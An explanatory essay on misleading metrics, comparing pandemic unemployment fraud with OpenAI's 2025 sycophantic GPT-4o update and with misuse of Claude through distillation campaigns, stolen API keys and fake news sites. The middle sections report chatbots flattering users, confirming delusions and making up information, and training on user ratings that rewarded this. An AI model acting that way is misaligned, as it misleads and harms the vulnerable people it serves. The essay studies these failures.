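Some auditors mainly blame the state agencies. Washington's fraud unit had nobody to look for patterns, and California waived a stop on suspect payments. Michigan's state auditors found that the state's agency had urged its staff not to find fraud. Agencies in the four states the OIG examined had suspended checks that applied to every unemployment programme, such as whether a claimant was able and available to work. In March 2020, only three of the 53 programmes took part in a shared system for spotting people who claimed in several states.

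Others blame the federal rules, above all self-certification, which left states with little to check on a PUA claim. Federal supervision was also slow. In July 2020 the Department of Labor told California that the state had no procedure for recalculating benefits when claimants failed to prove their earnings. California promised to fix this by the end of August. By then it had paid about $25.4 billion in PUA benefits and supplements. State officials have an obvious reason to favor this explanation. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2023), which oversees the state's unemployment department, complained to Congress that the Trump administration lacked interest in a coordinated response.

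The third explanation is that officials made a defensible choice to pay quickly and accept some fraud. The Department of Labor said a fast launch of a new benefit programme would normally take 30 to 48 months. States started PUA in an average of 38 days while dealing with about ten times as many claims as usual. In April 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to put speed first, while reminding them to limit fraud. GAO reviewed 30 studies of expanded unemployment benefits during the pandemic and earlier downturns, and found the expansions had helped stabilise the economy. Even with the fast launch, at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic-related benefits, and stricter checks would probably have made many of them wait longer.

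In the OIG's sample, the same four agencies, in the same months, paid likely fraudsters on 22 percent of PUA claims and under 3 percent of regular ones. Poor management by the agencies cannot easily explain such a large difference, so PUA's rules must have mattered a great deal. The comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because criminals chose the easiest target. If PUA had required proof of work, some of them would have filed more regular claims instead.

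The rules do not explain the differences between states, which were all under the same law. Likely fraud accounted for 19.2 percent of the benefits in California's sample and 2.2 percent in Kentucky's. Some of that gap may be due to chance, and criminals may have preferred California for other reasons, but states also made different choices. In GAO's survey of 48 state agencies (counting the District of Columbia), 35 percent said they had checked government identity documents for PUA in April 2020, and 85 percent said they did at the peak. Because the agencies reported this themselves, GAO could not say whether they had checked every claim or only some.

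Michigan is a difficult case for anyone who blames the agencies. The OIG judged 67.9 percent of the benefits in its sample there improper, the highest share of the four states, but only 3.9 percent likely fraudulent. Much of the error came from a PUA form that left out required questions about whether claimants could work. Discouraging staff from finding fraud would lower an agency's own fraud figure, but it could not have lowered the OIG's estimate in the same way. Michigan may have had many badly documented claims and relatively few fraudulent ones, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

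The need for speed justifies some of the missing checks much better than others. Asking every freelancer for tax records in April 2020 would have held up payments to people who needed them for rent, but searching the database each night for addresses with 50 claims would have delayed few honest claimants. Of the 25 likely fraudsters in the OIG's sample, 21 had used an address that its analysts had flagged. Federal News Network quotes Amy Simon, a former Labor Department official, who called the choice between preventing fraud and paying people a "false dichotomy" and said that fraudsters often had a "really smooth customer experience". Her argument applies to the address searches but is harder to apply to the tax records.

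All of this was harder than it looks in hindsight. States drew about $281 billion for the three main pandemic programmes by the end of July 2020, more than they drew in the following eight months. A safeguard that took until August to build would therefore have come too late for much of the money. Linda Miller, a former deputy director of the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, told Federal News Network that she did not think anyone had expected fraud on such a scale.

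The inspector general warned the department on 26 May 2020 that self-certification left PUA open to fraud, and argued that the law required claimants to document their work. The department read the law differently, and Congress did not change the law until December. The need for speed is a good defence of the decisions made in April but a poor one for keeping the same rules through the autumn, when officials had the warning, the reports from Washington and several months to act.

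### Looking first at the fastest growth

Investigators can find some frauds without estimating the total. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, Patrick McKenzie, a writer who used to work at the payments company Stripe, recommends listing new accounts by growth rate and looking at the fastest-growing first. He reasons that a fraudster has to keep claiming more to hide earlier lies, so fraudulent accounts tend to grow faster than honest ones.

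McKenzie's main example is Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota nonprofit that collected public money for children's meals. He puts its growth at 578 percent a year for two years, which would make it about 46 times as large. Uber averaged 226 percent a year during its period of rapid growth, a rate that would make an organisation about 11 times as large in two years, and its best year was 369 percent. These growth rates are McKenzie's and not an auditor's, but the comparison would still be striking if Feeding Our Future's true rate were half as high.

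Feeding Our Future signed up restaurants as supposed meal sites for children and claimed implausible numbers of meals at them. A denominator check would have helped here too. McKenzie describes claims for millions of meals in a community of tens of thousands of people, and remarks that in 2021 it was easy to find someone in Minneapolis who had used Uber but not someone who had eaten one of these meals. The case has led to more than 70 indictments and 50 guilty pleas.

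But according to McKenzie, investigators in Minnesota had been warning about the growth for years. He blames a lack of political will and officials' fear of being called racist, which the fraudsters exploited with a discrimination lawsuit. The investigators already knew what a list sorted by growth would have shown them. They needed the authority to stop payments while they visited the sites, and managers who would support them if the organisation sued.

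The method needs some adjustment for unemployment insurance, because a single claim pays roughly the same amount each week. An agency would have to track something that many claims share, such as an address, an email account or a bank account. One claimant in the OIG's sample had filed from a three-bedroom house that was also the address on 90 other claims, and had used an email address that appeared on 145 others. California paid 87 of the connected claims, worth about $1.6 million, and did not stop paying the sampled claimant until 164 days after the first payment. A daily list of the addresses with the most new claims would probably have flagged that house much sooner.

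Such a list will also include honest cases. An apartment block may appear as one address, and an account that goes from one claim to ten has grown by 900 percent, so the agency should set a minimum size and have someone review each case before it stops any payments. McKenzie gives the innocent example of a Fortune 500 company opening a new account. He also warns that fraud is easier to hide in a field where honest businesses are growing quickly. Growth of 1,000 percent a year would be implausible for a restaurant, but investors might expect it of an AI software company.

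## 2025 and 2026: chatbot behaviour that users like and that harms them

In April 2025, OpenAI tested several new versions of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on some users. They preferred one version's answers and came back to it more often. OpenAI finished releasing that version to everyone on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it praised them too much. The update had made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

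The people in the test really did like the new version. No thief or software bug had inflated the results, so a check that the figures were genuine would have found nothing wrong.

### How users' ratings changed the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company trains an update. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

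The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 70 percent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. If the primary signal counts for only 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

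The other changes concerned the model's memory of users and its use of fresher data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on how this began. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to choose between, and OpenAI trained early versions of GPT-4o heavily on their choices. These versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. The approach also raised the number of daily users so much that one person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump".

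By Twyman's law, a gain like that was a reason to look for a fault. A model that people like much more but that is hardly more capable may write more clearly, or it may flatter them. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

### Good test results and a team with doubts

In offline evaluations before launch, OpenAI tested the April update on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. The A/B test also went well. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do.

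*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users preferred the winning version, called HH inside the company, to the others and were more likely to return to it daily. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

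Return visits had been a good guide for Microsoft after Bing's ranking bug. But people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them, so here the return rate supported the wrong decision.

The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch look worse.

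None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few experts, and it relied on the numbers. That choice was more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a company that cancelled every update its testers found slightly odd would lose many good ones. But a short delay would have been far less disruptive than cancelling the update, and staff could have used the time to write a few hundred test questions to which flattery was the wrong answer.

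OpenAI interpreted its numbers as a sign of success, whereas the unemployment agencies had mostly attributed their surge to need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

### A rollback to another sycophantic version

Users began to complain almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

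User feedback helped cause the problem and also exposed it. A thumbs-up usually records a reaction to a single answer, but a compliment that is pleasant once may be tiresome by the twentieth time. A written complaint can also explain what is wrong. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may differ from the typical person in an A/B test.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. The restored version dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. If the current version already flatters people, an A/B test of the next one cannot show how far the model has drifted over several updates.

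An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails praising ChatGPT. The senders described incredible conversations with it, and wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

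### OpenAI's promises and later releases

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes:

- to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- to give more weight to spot checks by staff
- to let volunteers try some updates before launch
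- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the company's first post lacked detail, but he compared its longer account to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is apt, although an outage is much easier to notice.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic and gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it could not identify harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

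A further update on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company had worked on it with more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers that followed the company's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on prompts related to psychosis, and from 77 to 91 percent on prompts about suicide. Both versions probably did better in ordinary use than these scores suggest, because OpenAI built its new evaluations around cases its models were not yet handling well.

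It is harder to know whether OpenAI kept its promise about blocking launches, because a quietly cancelled launch leaves no public trace. In December 2025, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, but those employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model and may not have thought it was unsafe.

The pressure to please users continued. Many people found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. The goal in a linked memo was to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Google's competing products were also growing, so the new model's personality was only one possible reason for the pressure.

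An alarm that goes off only when daily users fall can flag a successful repair as a fault. If 5 percent of the visits to a chatbot happen because it flatters people, the company may lose those visits when it removes the flattery. The fall is then a sign that the repair worked, but managers who see only the fall will want to undo the repair.

In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which the Journal understood to include one-click feedback. He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep such signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing.

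OpenAI finally scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026 and said that 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The number was probably higher, since the Times reported hundreds of millions of daily users in spring 2025. Some people who still used GPT-4o objected strongly to losing it.

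### Experiments on flattery and trust

The GPT-4o episode is one case at one company. Researchers have since tested more systematically whether people prefer answers that are bad for them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Over a large set of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, the models did so 49 percent more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

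The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, each comparing people who got a sycophantic adviser with people who did not. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

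| Participants' response | Difference with sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25 to 62 percent higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10 to 28 percent lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9 to 15 percent higher |
| Trust in the model's ability | 6 to 8 percent higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 6 to 9 percent higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13 percent higher |

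(The last three rows leave out an experiment in which some participants thought a human had written the reply. Its results pointed the same way.)

A company that ran this as an A/B test would see better ratings, more trust and more return visits, and it would launch the sycophantic model. It would not see that users had become less willing to apologise to their friends, because that happens outside the product. Asking users whether the model was fair would not help much either, because participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest.

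Changing the tone is also unlikely to solve the problem, because a neutral reply can still tell users that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, humanlike replies with neutral ones and found no significant difference in how strongly they affected people's judgement.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so participants may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery. The main results also concern what people intended to do, not what they did. In the experiment on real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise. That objection does not apply to the imagined conflicts, which the researchers chose because most people thought the narrator was wrong. The effects were larger in those conflicts.

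### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

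Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. In some severe cases, Claude told users that they really were the targets of an organised conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

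The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The sample includes only users who leave ratings, so the size of the difference may not hold for everyone. But OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings in training.

The Decoder notes that the pattern reversed in some cases, with users tending to give poor ratings when they appeared to have acted on Claude's answers. Some who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their ratings depended on when they gave them. A person who likes a draft, sends it and then loses a friend over it has usually already given the thumbs-up, and few people go back to change it.

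Replacing users' ratings with a model's ratings does not necessarily solve this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during a chatbot's training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher and did not reliably discourage such answers.

### Where approval and benefit agree

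User ratings can still be useful. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations were about software development, and less than 1 percent of these had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer can run code before rating it, so the rating partly reflects whether the code works, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good.

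If most ratings come from coding and other practical tasks, a chatbot's overall approval can rise because it has become more useful for those tasks, even as its personal advice gets worse. A company would have to look at practical and personal conversations separately, much as an unemployment agency should calculate its processing rate separately for regular and PUA claims.

Making answers safer does not always make users like them less. OpenAI tested a feature that gives the model short safety summaries so that it can recognise a risk that builds up over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without it. An A/B test of such a feature can show that it does little damage to ordinary use, but cannot show that it protects anyone.

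### Counting users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that these percentages amounted to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

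These figures came from a statistical sample of conversations, so they are closer to a random audit than to anything the unemployment agencies did in 2020. They do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill. They also cannot show whether GPT-4o made matters worse, because they date from after the release of GPT-5 and the company had not been looking for such signs in the spring.

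But they help explain why an ordinary A/B test would miss the problem. In a test with 100,000 users, 0.07 percent is 70 people. Even if all 70 gave every answer a thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would fall by no more than about 0.07 percentage points, assuming everyone rated equally often. In practice, a person whose delusion the chatbot had confirmed might well give it a thumbs-up.

Other evidence suggests that heavy use can itself be a warning sign. In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released two studies of how ChatGPT affects people's emotions. One combined a survey of 4,076 users with more than four million of their conversations, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. In the other, 981 recruits used ChatGPT every day for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental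 and social outcomes, on average, were those who used it most. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this does not prove that the use harmed them. Either way, a company that counts extra hours of use as success will count some of its worst-off users as successes.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how common such crises are, but they prompted questions that the dashboards had not.

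### No attacker and few complaints

Impostor fraud has an attacker, and an investigator can often establish the facts by asking the person named on a claim whether they filed it. But if OpenAI had asked the users who gave the April update a thumbs-up whether they meant it, nearly all of them would presumably have said yes.

ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. While he believed it, he had no reason to complain, unlike people who had found out that their identities were stolen. Reports of this kind of harm are therefore more likely to come late, or from relatives and doctors. One support group has gathered about 250 cases, most of them involving ChatGPT.

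The incentives also differ. Fraud costs a benefits agency money, even if managers are slow to notice, whereas sycophancy can bring a company more users. Anyone who proposes removing sycophancy may therefore have to argue for accepting a lower headline metric.

This problem is easier than fraud in one respect, because no criminal is looking for a way around the checks. A good sycophancy test should therefore keep working for some time, unless developers train the model to pass it. Random audits can also work, but judging whether a conversation was good for the user is harder than finding out whether a claimant is real. Anthropic's automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the two ratings could still differ on whether a conversation was mildly or moderately harmful.

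### The state lawsuits

Families of users who died or became delusional began to sue OpenAI in 2025, and state governments followed, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida argues in its complaint that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner in order to maximise engagement and subscription revenue, according to the Miami Herald.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. The eight states share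 the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

The claim about motive goes further than the public evidence on the April update. OpenAI's account and the employees' interviews describe a company that trusted its engagement figures too much and overruled a warning. They do not show that anyone meant the model to flatter people. But the states could argue that the company's choices after May 2025 are harder to excuse, because by then it knew that users' ratings could lead to flattery.

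OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

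## 2025 and 2026: AI usage that comes from fraudulent or malicious accounts

Some users lie to AI companies about who they are and what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A dashboard that counted only accounts and messages would have shown these accounts as very active customers.

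The operators wanted Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models without permission. Anyone at Alibaba who wanted Claude's answers in bulk therefore had to hide their identity.

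### How misuse enters the growth figures

Misuse can add users, traffic or revenue, depending on how people get access. Some use a stolen API key, a long password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Others open false accounts, or buy a subscription and share it.

| Kind of misuse | Users | Traffic | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account with a stolen payment card | One more | Rises | Rises until the cardholder disputes the charge |
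| Stolen key of an existing customer | No change | Rises | Rises at the customer's expense |
| Premium subscription shared by a team | One more, however many people use it | Rises a lot | One more monthly fee |
| One person with many accounts | One more for each account | Rises | Depends on whether the accounts pay |

A shared subscription can lose money for the company even though the sale counts as growth, because the fee stays the same when ten people use it all day. One person using many accounts can also badly distort a user count. For example, a person in Bangladesh who used Claude to write false political news rotated through 29 accounts.

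These additions may still be too small to noticeably change a company's totals. If Claude handled a hypothetical 100 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's peak would be 3 percent of the traffic. An alarm set for a 25 percent rise or fall would not fire, and a few thousand extra accounts would be hard to notice among millions of users.

Misuse can look like good news even when usage is broken down by model or country, where it should be easier to see. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax, a Chinese company, was running a distillation campaign. Within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model, which would look like rapid adoption on a launch dashboard. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A sales manager could easily have mistaken them for growth in two attractive markets.

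### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) was the company's first published account of these campaigns. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

The companies mostly gained access through proxy services, which use large networks of fake accounts to resell access to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

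By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, the largest by Alibaba. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June, which gave an earlier count of Alibaba's campaign. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how active the accounts were.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
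|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Nobody types 860 messages a day, although a legitimate program can send that many. An office worker might send six a day. The true numbers per account were probably higher, because the same accounts often carried other customers' requests too. Even so, a search for unusually heavy users would have found some of these campaigns much more easily than others.

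Anthropic found the accounts largely by looking at what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent their requests at coordinated times. The requests often looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, as any business might. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

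Anthropic used technical details attached to the requests to work out who was responsible. The details led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own systems. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, and the timing of the requests fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

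The February report gives no starting dates for the campaigns, so it is harder to say how long they ran before anyone noticed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems. As with the banks in Washington and California, an outside company could see useful evidence of the problem.

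Alibaba's campaign lasted at least from late April into July. Even if the September total includes all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, it also includes about 122 million that were not in the letter. Either the campaign grew sharply after early June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed, or both.

When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Total traffic might have dipped briefly and then recovered, so Anthropic could not have judged from the total whether the ban had worked.

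Some of the traffic came from real people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One question could therefore count as usage at both companies. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the customers and their questions were genuine, this kind of traffic is hard to find by looking for fake activity.

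The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a rival gains, and a few thousand would not set off a volume alarm. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

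### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the models they allegedly copied from include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

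The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so one signal the agencies also recommend watching is the ratio of usage to subscriptions. This is a sensible counter-metric. If the number of subscribers rises by 10 percent and usage rises by 60 percent, either the new subscribers use the service much more than existing ones or several people share each new subscription.

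Another signal is a new account that uses the maximum allowance immediately, since most people try a product before they rely on it. An investigator who sorted accounts by growth would miss such an account because its usage is already at the limit.

The advisory's account of past events is less convincing. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so at least some of the dates are wrong or refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that saying the government knew about the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

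Chinese officials defend distillation as normal practice. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chinese regulators made a similar defence in private talks with US officials that month. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

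The defence is correct about the technique, as the US agencies themselves say, but it does not address the complaint about false identities and stolen cards. A company can train on the outputs of a model that anyone may download without creating 5,000 fake customers.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

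Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A large effect is therefore plausible, but the finding does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without the harvested answers. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without those answers, but only the companies have what they need to do this. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying.

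The dispute also involves a headline metric, DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which impressed many people in early 2025. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, outsiders mistook abilities copied from other models for low-cost innovation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That seems doubtful for models already trained, since a better defence at Anthropic cannot remove what Qwen has learned.

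### A month of hacking on stolen keys

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic believes one person carried out all the attacks. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

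The hacker worked for a month using only stolen API keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. A usage dashboard would have shown no new users. It might have shown several existing customers using Claude a little more, which most companies would welcome. The victims would have received the bills.

Anthropic does not say in its write-up which signal exposed the campaign. A customer who checked the bill could have spotted the extra usage, but a large company whose own usage is growing may not notice a few percent more. Reports of unexpected charges are therefore a useful but probably slow counter-metric for stolen keys.

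### One customer with 70 news sites

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used a single Claude account to supply at least 8,913 articles, in about 20 languages, to about 70 fake news websites. The articles carried the names of invented journalists. The agency took different political sides in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. Seventy matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters spread the articles.

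On Anthropic's dashboard, the agency would have looked like one busy customer with a normal volume of requests. Its software sent requests in a fixed format, with a set length and number of links per article, as a legitimate publisher's might.

The clearest warning came from activity outside Claude. On 11 September 2025, the websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Investigators then connected the sites to one operator through their shared hosting. Anthropic says it found the Claude account during its continuing work on influence operations in the region.

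The agency's own output figures were misleading too. It could have told a client that it had published nearly 9,000 articles on six continents, but most of the ones Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

Anthropic learned of two other operations in the same report through tips. Researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project led it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on information that led to one in Kenya. Neither tip depended on a change in Anthropic's usage figures.

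### Compared with benefit fraud

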